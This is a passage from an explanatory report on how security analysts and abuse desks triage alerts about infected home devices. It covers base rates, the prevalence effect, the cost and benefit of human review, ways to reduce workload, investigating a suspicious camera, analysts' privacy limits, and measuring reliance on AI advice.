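Most of this fall in precision again follows from Bayes' rule, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that false alarms damage judgement. A precision of 0.80 means that participants in the 50% group escalated four true alerts for every false one. They had seen equal numbers of each, so a true alert was four times as likely as a false one to be escalated. If people with the same skill saw 7 true alerts and 43 false ones, their ratio of true to false escalations would be 4 × 7/43, or about 0.65 to 1, which is a precision of 0.39. The change in base rate alone therefore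 predicts a fall from 0.80 to 0.39, and the observed figure was 0.33. Using means instead of medians, precision in the 86% group was 0.42, slightly better than predicted.

The other averages are consistent with this. The mean sensitivity and mean share of correct answers imply that the 50% group escalated about 28% of the false alerts it saw, and the 86% group about 23%. The 86% group escalated more false alarms in total because it had more of them to judge. The results can therefore be explained without Layman and Roden's suggestion that seeing more true alerts helped the 50% group learn to recognise false ones.

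The extra time is harder to dismiss. People in the 86% group spent 37% longer on each alert, perhaps because they had seen too few real attacks to recognize one. A queue full of false alarms may therefore take analysts longer than you would expect from the number of alerts.

The results are weak evidence for or against a decline in sensitivity. With only seven true alerts, one more miss lowers a person's sensitivity by 14 percentage points. Mean sensitivity did drop from 0.78 to 0.69, and a larger study might have found a real decline.

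### When real attacks are very rare

There is better evidence that people miss more attacks when attacks are rarer. Layman and Roden compare their result with a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people handled 300 emails and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, when each participant received only about three.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, a well-known finding in visual search that psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers. According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, people mostly become more reluctant to report that a target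 is present, so they miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms. They also give up searching sooner.

Few remedies are known. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues that tried seven, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only one helped, which was adding short periods when targets were frequent and people got feedback, but it also increased false alarms. This method resembles planting test alerts in an analyst's queue.

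The relevant rate for an analyst is the detector's precision, the share of alerts in the queue that are real. In the first row of the table of homes, 12.5% of alerts are real, close to the 14% in Layman and Roden's harder condition. At the lower base rate with the same detector, only 0.5% are real, a smaller share than any Sawyer and Hancock tested. An abuse desk with that queue should expect even careful staff to miss infections. A desk that receives only reports of Mirai probes probably sees mostly real cases.

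None of these experiments used alerts about home devices. The prevalence effect has appeared in such different tasks that it probably occurs at an abuse desk too, but its size there is unknown.

Missing information may make analysts' judgments worse. Layman and Roden cite experiments on other alarm systems in which operators who could not check an alarm tended either to obey every alarm or to ignore them all. Abuse-desk staff often cannot check the alerts they receive.

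### What analysts mean by a false positive

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres, mostly in Britain. The title comes from one lead analyst's estimate that 99% of his centre's alarms were false, but "we still have to look at them". In the survey, one respondent reported that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200.

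The interviewees used "false positive" to mean two different things. A false alarm is an alert with no security event behind it. One centre's customer sold a drop table, a kind of folding side table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. Many companies knowingly run an outdated version of Java, for example, so a rule that detects it will fire constantly. The interviewees attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

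In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of an American supercomputing centre. They classified 49% of the alerts as benign triggers and at least 27% as failed attack attempts. Almost none belonged to successful attacks. The centre's network is unusually open to researchers around the world, so the exact percentages may not hold even for other SOCs.

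The distinction affects what an operator should fix. A better-written rule could ignore furniture sales, but it couldn't determine whether a company has accepted the risk of old software, because the traffic doesn't contain that information. At home, a hobbyist's scanning of the internet from a spare computer would be a benign trigger, but abuse-desk staff could learn this only from the householder or earlier correspondence.

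Failed attacks should be easier to deal with. Automated scanners constantly try to log in to home routers, and an alert for every attempt would hide the few that succeeded. For a provider, the useful evidence is usually what the device does after a login attempt, such as starting to scan other devices.

Alahmadi and colleagues also heard that analysts who monitor other companies' networks report too much, because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines. One of Layman and Roden's volunteers escalated doubtful alerts for a similar reason, "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". Analysts at an abuse desk may feel the opposite pressure, because a customer who loses service by mistake will complain at once.

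### Why reviewing every alert can let more attacks through

Human review does reduce false alarms, but it has a price in missed attacks. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, model a system with three detectors that raises an alert if any one of them does. Before any review, it catches 98.4% of attacks and flags 14.3% of harmless cases. Analysts review a randomly chosen share r of the alerts. They confirm 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless cases. Software acts on all the alerts that nobody reviews. The results are then:

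- Attacks that lead to action: 0.984 × (0.90r + 1 − r)
- Harmless cases that lead to action: 0.143 × (0.05r + 1 − r)

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless cases acted on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.143 |
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| All | 0.885 | 0.007 |

Going from 12% to full review therefore cuts false alarms from 0.126 to 0.007 but lowers detection from 0.971 to 0.885.

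The loss of detection, which the paper presents as counterintuitive, follows from the analyst's role. Analysts who can only confirm or dismiss alerts cannot catch attacks the detector missed, and every real attack they dismiss lowers detection. If they confirm 90% of the real attacks they review, detection after full review cannot exceed 90%, even with a perfect detector.

In the model, 2% of cases are attacks. Out of 10,000 cases, reviewing all of them instead of 12% would let about 17 more attacks through but spare about 1,170 harmless cases from action. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful quarantine, as in the earlier cost example, full review is easily the better choice.

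Both formulas in Aljumaily and colleagues' model change linearly with r, so if every review costs the same, the cheapest choice is to review either every alert or none. The formulas therefore don't show that the best amount of review lies somewhere in between, as the paper argues. An intermediate amount could be best if analysts reviewed the most doubtful alerts first, or became less accurate as their workload grew. The model includes neither effect, and the paper lists both omissions among its limitations.

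The assumption about unreviewed alerts matters even more. In the model, software acts on them, and the action always works. Many operators would instead leave these alerts in the queue until somebody approved a response. If unreviewed alerts never get a response, reviewing 12% of all alerts catches only about 11% of attacks (0.984 × 0.12 × 0.90), while reviewing all of them still catches 88.5%. Adding analysts then increases detection, the reverse of the model's result. Before applying that result, an operator needs to know what happens to its own unreviewed alerts.

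Review can also raise detection indirectly. A provider that acts automatically may have to set its detector very strictly to avoid cutting off innocent customers, and a strict detector misses more infections. With analysts to filter the results, the provider can use a more sensitive setting. For example, if the strict setting catches 60% of infections and the sensitive one catches 95%, the sensitive setting still catches 85.5% after review by the analysts in the model. Analysts with enough time and authority can also find new cases, for instance by confirming one infected camera and then looking for other homes that contact the same control server.

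### Four ways to reduce the load

A provider can improve the detector, group similar alerts, let software close some alerts, or assign alerts to analysts more carefully. The next table applies each option to the example of one million homes, with 0.15% infected and a 1% false-positive rate. The assumed effects are illustrative.

| Remedy | Assumption | Items to judge | Infected homes in the queue | Shifts |
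|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 11,410 alerts | 1,425 | 238 |
| More accurate detector | False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 2,424 alerts | 1,425 | 50 |
| Two detectors that must agree | Each has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent | 1,454 alerts | 1,354 | 30 |
| Grouping | Ten alerts per group, and a group takes as long as one alert | 1,141 groups | 1,425 | 24 |
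| Automatic closure | Software closes 80% of false alerts and 2% of true ones | 3,394 alerts | 1,397 | 71 |
| Better assignment | Same alerts, different analysts | 11,410 alerts | 1,425 | 238 |

Better detectors are the most attractive remedy where they are possible, because a lower false-positive rate saves work without hiding any infections. According to *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), detection rules cause significantly more needless work if they fire repeatedly for the same event, do not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, or look for a stand-in for malicious behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. Rules that match very general characteristics also add work, although security teams write them that way in the hope of catching more. One SOC cut its workload without losing coverage by applying the paper's design principles.

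Combining weak signals can help even more. Roelofs (2024) tested a model that pooled alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and the model found all 592 attacks with only two false positives. Such a result is plausible because two independent detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would both flag a clean home only once in 10,000 times. In the example, this raises precision to 93%.

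Agreement between sources is more informative when the sources are independent. Two anomaly detectors might flag a firmware update for the same reason, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. A report from a honeypot and an odd traffic pattern at the provider are more nearly independent. Few home networks have as many separate sources as a large company does.

An analyst should not have to judge each camera's alert separately when a camera maker issues an update and thousands of cameras suddenly contact a new server. DeepCASE, a system that Ndichu and colleagues describe in their survey, groups security events that occurred in similar contexts, and analysts then label whole groups. In tests that included real company data, it reduced analysts' workload by 90.5%. It needs past data to work well, and an attacker could in theory confuse it by inserting misleading events.

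Grouping alerts is risky because one verdict covers many cases. If an analyst wrongly judges a group of 1,000 homes harmless, all 1,000 stay infected. Checking a few members of each large group would take little effort by comparison. Analysts also need a way to split a group, because an infected camera may receive the same update on the same day as clean ones and be grouped with them.

**Automatic closure.** Software can learn from analysts' past decisions which alerts they usually dismiss. *CORTEX* (2025) cites AACT, a system that closes benign alerts this way and escalates critical ones, with substantial savings and few missed threats. Ndichu and colleagues give under 2% as a typical limit on the share of malicious alerts that such a filter may suppress. In the example, a filter at that limit removes about 29 infected homes from the queue. As with any suppression rule, nobody would notice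 these misses unless analysts checked a sample of the closed alerts.

Analysts' past verdicts are also imperfect training data. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 working analysts six cases from their own SOC. The analysts' verdicts were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the real cause. Software trained on the verdicts would copy the 17% that were wrong, and training it on the written explanations too would add many more errors. The study covers a single SOC, and abuse-desk verdicts may be even less reliable.

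**Assignment under workload limits.** The last remedy keeps the same queue and analysts but assigns alerts so that more verdicts are correct. Suppose Ana judges camera alerts correctly 90% of the time and router alerts 80% of the time, while Ben manages 60% and 75%. Each has time for one more alert, and one of each kind is waiting. If Ana takes the router alert because it arrived first, and Ben takes the camera alert, the expected number of correct verdicts is 1.4. Swapping the alerts raises it to 1.65.

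*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that makes this kind of choice for a whole batch of cases. One model estimates how likely software is to be right about each case. Another estimates the same for each analyst, based on past cases that were each judged by only one analyst. A solver then searches for the assignments expected to produce the most correct decisions within each analyst's daily limit. The training gives more weight to cases where a mistake would do more harm.

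In simulated fraud detection, the system reduced the cost of errors by a modest 8.4% on average. The nine "analysts" were computer-generated, and their errors followed a formula the researchers had chosen, whereas real analysts perform worse on some days than others. The method also requires records of which past verdicts were correct, and for home devices providers often never find this out. An abuse desk with two or three employees would probably gain more from the other remedies.

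Fixing the alert queue does not help analysts catch attacks that never appear in it. Yang and colleagues traced 11 successful attacks during the period their data covers, and 4 of them could not be detected from the network alerts.

### Fatigue and staffing

Researchers often blame missed attacks on alert fatigue, but they use the term loosely. Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring three signs of it: the share of alerts that nobody judges, the share of benign alerts that analysts wrongly call malicious, and the drop in accuracy since the start of a shift. Each operator would set its own limit for each sign. The signs can have different causes. A rising share of unjudged alerts may mean that the team is too small, while a drop in accuracy late in the shift suggests tiredness.

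In a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 12 of 20 respondents agreed that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts, and 4 disagreed. They also describe "alarm burnout", in which tedious checking eventually makes people stop responding properly. Their example is the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A detection tool caught the malware and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm on, but staff at the security centre in Minneapolis did nothing. Many earlier false alarms may have made the staff sceptical, though that is hard to establish afterwards.

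Tired or overloaded analysts also take shortcuts. According to Ndichu and colleagues, they suppress whole categories of alerts, look only at those marked severe, or trust the tool's severity score too readily. An attacker who knows this can choose activity that scores low.

Measurements of declining accuracy are much harder to find. Layman and Roden asked participants to rate their mental effort, frustration and other aspects of workload, and found no significant differences between the two groups. But the sessions lasted about an hour, which is too short to test the effects of months of false alarms. Participants sped up as they went along, and the researchers could not tell whether they were learning or getting tired. Both groups also judged the same number of alerts, so the experiment does not show how many alerts a person can handle in a day before accuracy falls.

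Until somebody measures that, the only firm limit is time. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each alert can judge 48 in an eight-hour shift without a break, or 96 at five minutes each. Participants in the experiment took about 20 seconds per alert, but they had everything they needed on one screen.

Detectors can produce far more alerts than these limits allow. The SOC that Yang and colleagues studied had nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. At five minutes per alert, reviewing even the quietest day's alerts would have taken 250 analysts. Since 2020 the centre has used a router that automatically blocks the addresses behind some of the alerts. Erbacher describes a more extreme case, in which a detector checks every packet entering a large network and wrongly flags 0.37% of them. Keeping up would take about 37,000 analysts per shift. The example is unrealistic,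 but it shows that a false-positive rate below 1% means little without knowing how many items the detector checks.

By contrast, a provider that relies on a narrow abuse feed has a light workload. Over ten and a half months, the feed that Çetin and colleagues studied listed 658 different Mirai-infected addresses in the provider's networks. At ten minutes each, judging them all would take about 14 shifts. But the feed covered only a small part of the infections.

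Average alert counts can also mislead a manager deciding how many analysts to hire. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that the worst failures come from sudden surges in alerts, and proposes forecasting them. Suppose a team can judge 100 alerts a day and usually receives 90. If 500 arrive one day, 400 are left over, and the team needs 40 days to catch up because it can clear only ten extra a day. An infected camera near the back of the queue keeps attacking all that time unless software contains it first.

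A provider could see a surge in alerts because of a new Mirai variant or an update that makes a popular television look suspicious. If the cause is an update, one analyst needs to recognise the pattern and dismiss the whole group. A new variant requires quick action on many homes, and extra analysts may not be enough because the capacity to respond is also limited. At the provider in Çetin and colleagues' study, the walled garden sometimes filled up, and customers then received only an email.

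## Investigating an alert about a device in someone's home

An analyst who opens an alert about a home camera must work out what happened from partial evidence, without seeing or touching the camera. A sensible order is to confirm the traffic, identify the device, check what others know about the addresses it contacted, look for harmless explanations, judge the severity, and record the reasons and any remaining doubt.

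### A camera that contacts hundreds of strangers

Suppose security software on a home router raises an alert because a living-room camera that normally contacts three servers has contacted 400 unfamiliar addresses in an hour.

The analyst first opens the connection records to check that the traffic matches the alert. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, warn of "lucky hits", in which a loosely written signature happens to match random bytes in harmless traffic. The records also show whether the 400 addresses replied. If almost none did, the camera was probably scanning, because a device with a real reason to contact a server usually gets an answer. An analyst at an internet provider also has to check which customer had the address when the traffic was seen, since providers reassign addresses and a mistake would identify the wrong household.

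The next step is to identify the device. Router software can usually do this, but a provider generally can't, because all the devices in the home share one public IP address. Householders often have trouble finding the infected device too.

Whether network traffic is suspicious depends partly on which device sent it. Visits to shopping sites are normal from a laptop, but from a camera they may mean that someone is using it as a proxy. The Aisuru botnet's operators rent out infected cameras for this purpose, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

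The analyst then looks up the addresses in outside reputation services such as VirusTotal, which collects security companies' verdicts on files, websites and internet addresses. A match with a known control server is strong evidence of infection, but the lack of a match proves little, because infected devices scan mostly random addresses and botnet operators change their servers. According to Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?*, Aisuru's newer proxy software finds its control servers through a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain. The operators can therefore move to a new server without updating the infected devices, so lists of known server addresses soon become outdated.

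The analyst next considers harmless explanations. Krebs on Security (2016) described a Foscam camera that kept contacting more than a dozen hosts in almost as many countries. The cause was a peer-to-peer feature for remote viewing, which the maker had switched on by default, not a hack. A dozen foreign addresses are therefore poor evidence of infection, although this feature is unlikely to explain 400 in an hour.

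The following table compares four explanations for unusual camera traffic. The patterns are typical, and individual products vary.

| What to check | Infection | Firmware update | Owner viewing remotely | Intruder with a valid password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses contacted | Hundreds when scanning, few when flooding a target | A few belonging to the maker or its hosting company | The maker's servers and often the owner's phone | The maker's servers and often the intruder's device |
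| Replies | Few when scanning, many when relaying proxy traffic | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Main flow of data | Small probes, large floods or relayed traffic | A download, then a restart | A steady upload of video | A steady upload of video |
| Same model in other homes | Some affected, often at different times | Many do the same within days | No common pattern | Usually no common pattern |
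| Best confirmation | Contact with a honeypot or known control server | A new version number that matches the maker's release | The owner confirms watching | Login records, and a household where nobody was watching |

Some clues that seem useful don't distinguish between these cases. Remote viewing often uses UDP, a way of sending data without first setting up a connection, but Bitsight found that UDP also made up 55% of Aisuru's attack traffic. The best clue may also be one the analyst can't see. For example, Krebs on Security (2026) describes the Kimwolf botnet scanning a home's local network, and a provider can't see those scans.

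To judge severity, the analyst considers both the probability of an infection and the harm it would do. Suppose 20% of alerts like this one are real, and a device's connections go mostly unanswered in 90% of infections but only 3% of harmless cases. The odds of infection start at 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Seeing mostly unanswered connections multiplies them by 0.90/0.03 = 30, which gives odds of 7.5, or a probability of 88%.

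Suppose the reputation check finds nothing, as it does for half of infections and 90% of harmless cases. The odds of infection fall to 7.5 × 0.50/0.90, or about 4.2, and the probability to 81%. With the losses in the earlier cost example, quarantine has a lower expected loss than doing nothing at any probability above 20%, so the empty result shouldn't change the decision. These numbers are illustrative, and multiplying the odds assumes that the two clues are independent among infected cameras and among harmless ones.

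Finally, the analyst writes down the reasons. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) includes a checklist of what a SOC report should contain: the device's name and role, details of the destination, the outside sources consulted, and whether a person or an automatic process caused the event. If the evidence is insufficient, the report should also list the analyst's further inquiries. A useful note for the camera would be: "Probed 400 addresses, 6 replied. No reputation match. Maker lists no update this month. Owner not yet asked about new settings. Infection likely, about 80%." A colleague who later hears from the owner can then see which doubt the answer resolves. AI agents can also gather such evidence and draft the report, and *LEGION* (2026) tests them on this task.

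### When the intruder has the password

When an intruder logs in to a home camera with the right password, the camera contacts its usual cloud service and uploads video, just as it does for the owner. A signature detector has no attack pattern to match, and an anomaly detector may treat the uploads as normal. If the intruder was already watching while the anomaly detector was being trained on the home's traffic, the training data includes the intrusion.

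Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported a case of this kind in October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack Dahua IP Cameras in Ukraine Using P2P Access* (2026), attackers reached Dahua cameras through Easy4IP, a cloud service for remote viewing. The cameras had predictable serial numbers, and the attackers got in through weak passwords or firmware flaws. eSecurity Planet's *Dahua Cameras Hijacked Through Cloud Access, Even Behind Firewalls* (2026) notes that the attacks worked even on cameras behind firewalls.

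Remote viewing services get through a home router using UDP hole punching. The camera and the viewer's phone both contact the maker's server, which sends each the other's address. They then send packets to each other, and the router lets the phone's packets in because they look like replies to the camera. Krebs on Security (2019) reported that one group of vulnerable cameras used UDP port 32100 for this service. Traffic to that port is a good sign that somebody is using remote viewing, but it doesn't identify the viewer.

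Even a full record of the traffic may not show what a camera did. *WiFinger* (2025) found that taking a photo or starting a recording through the app left no characteristic traffic pattern on some cameras, including models from Wyze and Xiaomi.

The maker's login records are more useful, because they can show a new phone, an unfamiliar country or two people watching at once. But a login from abroad could come from a burglar planning a break-in or from the owner on holiday. Only the household can say who was watching, who else knows the password, whether someone with access has moved out, and whether the camera has been turning by itself. The analyst also has to consider who will receive these questions, since the account holder may be the person misusing the camera.

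In *Enabling Collaborative Anomaly Exploration in Smart Homes*, Alsufyani, Rana and Perera (2025) propose software that handles low-risk events itself, alerts the occupant to high-risk ones, and uses the occupant's feedback to improve. They based the proposal on a questionnaire answered by 40 people and focus groups with 36 of them. However, a stranger watching a camera through a valid account produces traffic that looks low-risk, so the software might never ask the occupant about it. It would be better to ask whenever the household's answer would help distinguish between the remaining explanations. The participants discussed imaginary scenarios and most had postgraduate degrees, so the study is better evidence of what educated users want than of how accurately a typical household would answer.

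### Whether a fixed procedure improves verdicts

Kersten and colleagues developed their procedure with three senior analysts at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven. It has 13 steps in four stages. The analyst checks whether the alert is relevant, looks at earlier and simultaneous alerts, gathers information about the affected machine, and then looks for evidence that an attack took place and that it succeeded. One step is meant to rule out harmless sources such as backups, software updates and known scanners.

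The researchers tested the procedure on ten junior analysts, all newly hired interns. Five learned the procedure and five received only the SOC's usual training. The researchers prepared 200 alerts, 22 of them from malware attacks that they had replayed into the system. Each analyst judged 80 alerts and decided whether to escalate each one. A senior analyst then labelled 50 of the 200 without knowing which came from the replayed attacks, and the accuracy figures cover only those 50.

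| Correct verdicts | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that deserved escalation | 39 of 44 (89%) | 29 of 44 (66%) |
| Alerts that did not | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |
| Total | 92 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

The whole improvement came from catching more attacks. Analysts reached a correct verdict 92% of the time with the procedure and 82% without it, so a correct verdict was 1.12 times as likely with the procedure. The abstract describes them as 2.5 times more likely to be accurate, but that figure is the ratio of the odds, 92 to 8 versus 82 to 18.

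Analysts without the procedure tended to dismiss an alert after a single clue. One dismissed an alert about a botnet's control server because the connection had only ten packets, which was "below 50". That threshold came from alerts about password guessing. Two others dismissed a malware alert of a type that was usually false. Analysts who followed the procedure recognized this one as real because they checked the surrounding alerts and found another involving the same address.

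The size of the benefit is uncertain. The first five recruits got the procedure and the next five did not, so a less able second group could explain some of the difference. Three of the analysts without the procedure caught only 12 of 24 attack alerts between them, while the other two caught 17 of 20, about the same rate as the group with it. All the attacks involved malware, and the researchers did not measure how long the procedure took.

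An abuse desk could follow only part of this procedure. Staff can check how specific a feed's label is and whether the customer has appeared before, but they rarely have a device's logs or know its normal behaviour. Such gaps can mislead people. In the experiment, one analyst escalated a harmless scan because they could not see the affected machine's behaviour, although nearly every other step pointed to dismissal. A version for homes should therefore tell staff to mark a missing observation as unknown instead of treating it as a warning sign.

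### A tool that prompts analysts for missing evidence

Kersten, Beelen and colleagues examined how analysts investigate alerts without a set procedure in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (2025). Five interns with about three months' experience at a commercial SOC thought aloud through 400 investigations of 200 alerts, 22 of which came from replayed attacks.

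The interns gathered information about the affected machine in 97% of investigations. They considered the rule behind the alert in only 53% and related alerts in 48%. They often remembered that a type of alert was common, but almost never looked up how often it had fired. Investigating an attack alert took a median of eight actions, twice as many as for a harmless one.

Some of the shortcuts were sensible. In 24 investigations of harmless alerts, analysts cited a "404" reply, meaning the requested web page does not exist, as a direct reason for dismissing the alert. If the supposedly malicious page was gone, the machine could not have downloaded anything from it, so more research would have wasted time.

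The researchers then built a support tool with a tab for each stage of the 2023 procedure. It filled in easily available facts, prepared searches for past and related alerts, and let analysts tick off what they had checked. About a year after the first experiment, four new interns used it for 36 investigations of 18 alerts from the original set.

Analysts using the tool considered the rule in all 36 investigations and related alerts in 32. They took a median of 5.5 actions for attack alerts, compared with eight in the earlier group. The tool made no clear difference to the number of actions for harmless alerts. One analyst kept researching an attacker's address after establishing that no connection had succeeded, which added nothing to the verdict.

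This is good evidence that the tool reminded people to look in more places, but weaker evidence that it made them faster, because the researchers counted actions instead of minutes and compared interns from different years. They also didn't report whether verdicts became more accurate. For a home alert, the most useful part of such a tool is probably the automatic search for earlier cases, since an abuse desk already has those records.

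### Software that learns which evidence to show

Filling in every stage can give a beginner too much information. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested software that selects the evidence most relevant to each alert. It learns from records of what analysts asked to see in past investigations.

The researchers had no such records from real analysts, so they trained programs to act as analysts. These simulated analysts requested groups of traffic data, such as packet counts, and classified each event. ContextBuddy learned to imitate their requests. When the simulated analysts worked with ContextBuddy, their F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, rose by 2.5% on one public dataset and 9% on another. This shows that the method can work between programs. The evidence from human analysts comes from a separate, much smaller experiment.

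Thirteen people took part in the study, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. They judged four alerts in each of three conditions: with all the data, with only the data ContextBuddy selected, and with the option to switch between the two.

| | All data | ContextBuddy's selection | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Mean time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |

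The selection reduced the time by 24%. Accuracy rose by 21.1 percentage points (reported as 21.1%), a relative rise of about 32%. The participants were also more accurate than ContextBuddy alone, which scored 75% on the 12 alerts in the experiment.

Each condition had only 52 verdicts, and 11 more were correct with the selected data than with the full data. Seven of those 11 were for difficult false positives, which nobody had judged correctly with the full data. The average gain would therefore depend heavily on how many such alerts a real queue contained.

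Accuracy fell back to its original level when participants could look at data beyond the selection. The extra data may have confused them, but this condition always came last, so they may also have been tired. Professional analysts might make better use of the extra data. New abuse-desk staff may be more like these participants than experienced SOC analysts are, so a short, well-chosen display is worth testing with them. The display can't include evidence the provider never had, such as whether the owner was watching the camera.

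### Knowing the network

Experienced analysts often resolve alerts using what they know about their own network. For *Supporting intrusion detection work practice*, Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi (2009) interviewed 11 practitioners, held two group discussions and surveyed 54 analysts. They illustrate the work with Marcus, a composite character who finds 38 alerts one morning. He immediately dismisses an alert about a web server attack because the target machine doesn't run a web server, and another about a Windows attack because the target runs Linux. Someone unfamiliar with the network would have had to look up both facts, even with better security training than Marcus.

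Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015), in *Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection*, tested people with and without security knowledge on a simplified intrusion detection system. Those with it recognised more malicious events and raised fewer false alarms. Their knowledge helped less in judging whether a sequence of events amounted to an attack, and the researchers concluded that this takes knowledge of the particular network. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* cites the study as showing that local knowledge had more effect on accuracy than general expertise. That slightly overstates the finding, because the study compared levels of security knowledge and inferred the importance of local knowledge from the limits of general expertise.

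*Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator* (Sommestad and Hunstad, 2013) compared a detector's alarms with those that remained after a system administrator reviewed them. During four days of attacks on five networks, the review significantly raised the share of alarms that were real, without significantly reducing detection. The result supports using a knowledgeable reviewer, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the administrator's local knowledge rather than general skill.

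An analyst cannot know thousands of homes as well as Marcus knows his company. One who serves 10,000 homes with 24 devices each is responsible for 240,000 devices. The closest substitute for that knowledge is a profile of how each product normally behaves. If thousands of cameras of one model normally contact the same three servers, the analyst can recognise unusual behaviour by one of them, even in a home nobody has investigated before. A security vendor or device maker is better placed than a provider to build these profiles because it can often tell which model produced the traffic.

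Product profiles fail when the whole product is compromised. Videostrong infected its own set-top boxes, so every box of a model could behave alike and still be malicious. The analyst also needs an independent standard, such as the maker's published list of permitted connections or a honeypot report, and should be wary of the list if the maker is a suspect.

A home's history can supply some of the missing detail, such as a false alarm from the same camera after its last update. Colleagues' notes help too. Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi found in *I know my network* that analysts collaborate much more than the usual picture of a lone expert suggests. The analyst still has to ask the household for facts about the family, such as whether a grandmother abroad checks the camera every evening.

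### Limiting what staff can see

The information that helps an analyst recognise normal behaviour also reveals how people live, even when the traffic is encrypted. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2025), the sizes and numbers of packets can disclose sensitive facts about devices and their users. For most of the cameras and doorbells that *WiFinger* discusses, changes in traffic volume can show whether the device is on or has detected motion. An abuse-desk employee could use a week of such data to work out when people move around their living room.

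Participants in Alsufyani and colleagues' focus groups already worried about their devices constantly collecting data. Giving security staff open access to the traffic would let another group of strangers see into the home.

A provider or vendor can limit this by releasing data in stages. The analyst first sees the alert and the customer's earlier cases. If those aren't enough to decide the case, the analyst could see summary counts for the flagged device over the past hour, such as the number of addresses it contacted and the share that replied. For the camera in the example, these counts are enough to recognise a scan. The analyst would have to record a reason to see the list of addresses, and should almost never need the contents of the traffic.

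More data doesn't always help explain an alert. A month of traffic from a home camera may look the same whether the owner or an intruder was watching. In that case, inspecting it would intrude on the family's privacy without resolving the doubt, so the analyst should ask the householder or, with permission, check the account's login records. The GDPR's data minimisation principle supports this approach because it restricts personal data to what the purpose requires.

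The system can also protect the customer's privacy by hiding their name until an employee needs to contact them, logging every time an employee opens household data, and deleting the data when the case closes. Looking up an address's reputation on an outside service reveals to that service that someone's device has contacted the address. Analysts can avoid this by downloading the reputation list and searching it locally.

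Product profiles also protect privacy better than detailed histories of each home. The company can build a profile of how a camera model behaves from the combined figures of thousands of homes, without letting an analyst browse any one family's traffic. The histories can stay on the home router, and the software can send out only the part relevant to an alert.

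## Using explanations and AI assistants without over-relying on them

Many security tools give the analyst a suggested verdict as well as evidence. A dashboard might rate a camera alert as 85% likely to indicate an infection, or an AI assistant might explain why the camera seems to be scanning the internet. This advice can correct an analyst's mistake, but it can also lead the analyst to abandon a correct verdict. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

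### Measuring how advice changes a verdict

To measure either one, a researcher needs to know the analyst's verdict before the advice, so the analyst judges the alert alone, then sees the advice and gives a final verdict. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) used a similar order for phishing emails and intrusion detection, with each participant working alone and then with an AI assistant. Switching to the advice is justified if the first verdict was wrong and the advice was right, and unjustified if the reverse is true.

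Suppose an analyst sorts 100 alerts about home devices into infections and harmless cases, with advice from software that classifies 80 of them correctly.

| First verdict | Advice | Alerts | Switched to the advice | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62 | – | 62 |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | 12 (justified) | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 (unjustified) | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | – | 0 |
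| Total | | 100 | 18 | 78 |

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) calculates three rates from the cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice. There are 28 such cases here. The switch rate is the share of these cases in which the person adopts the advice (18 of 28, or 64%). Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the person adopts (6 of 10, or 60%), and under-reliance is the share of right advice that the person does not adopt (6 of 18, or 33%).

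The analyst's accuracy rises from 72% to 78%, even though the analyst abandoned most of the correct verdicts that wrong advice contradicted. Final verdicts alone would not reveal these reversals, because they would show only that the analyst agreed with 16 of the 20 wrong suggestions. In 10 of those 16 cases, the analyst had already made the same mistake without help.

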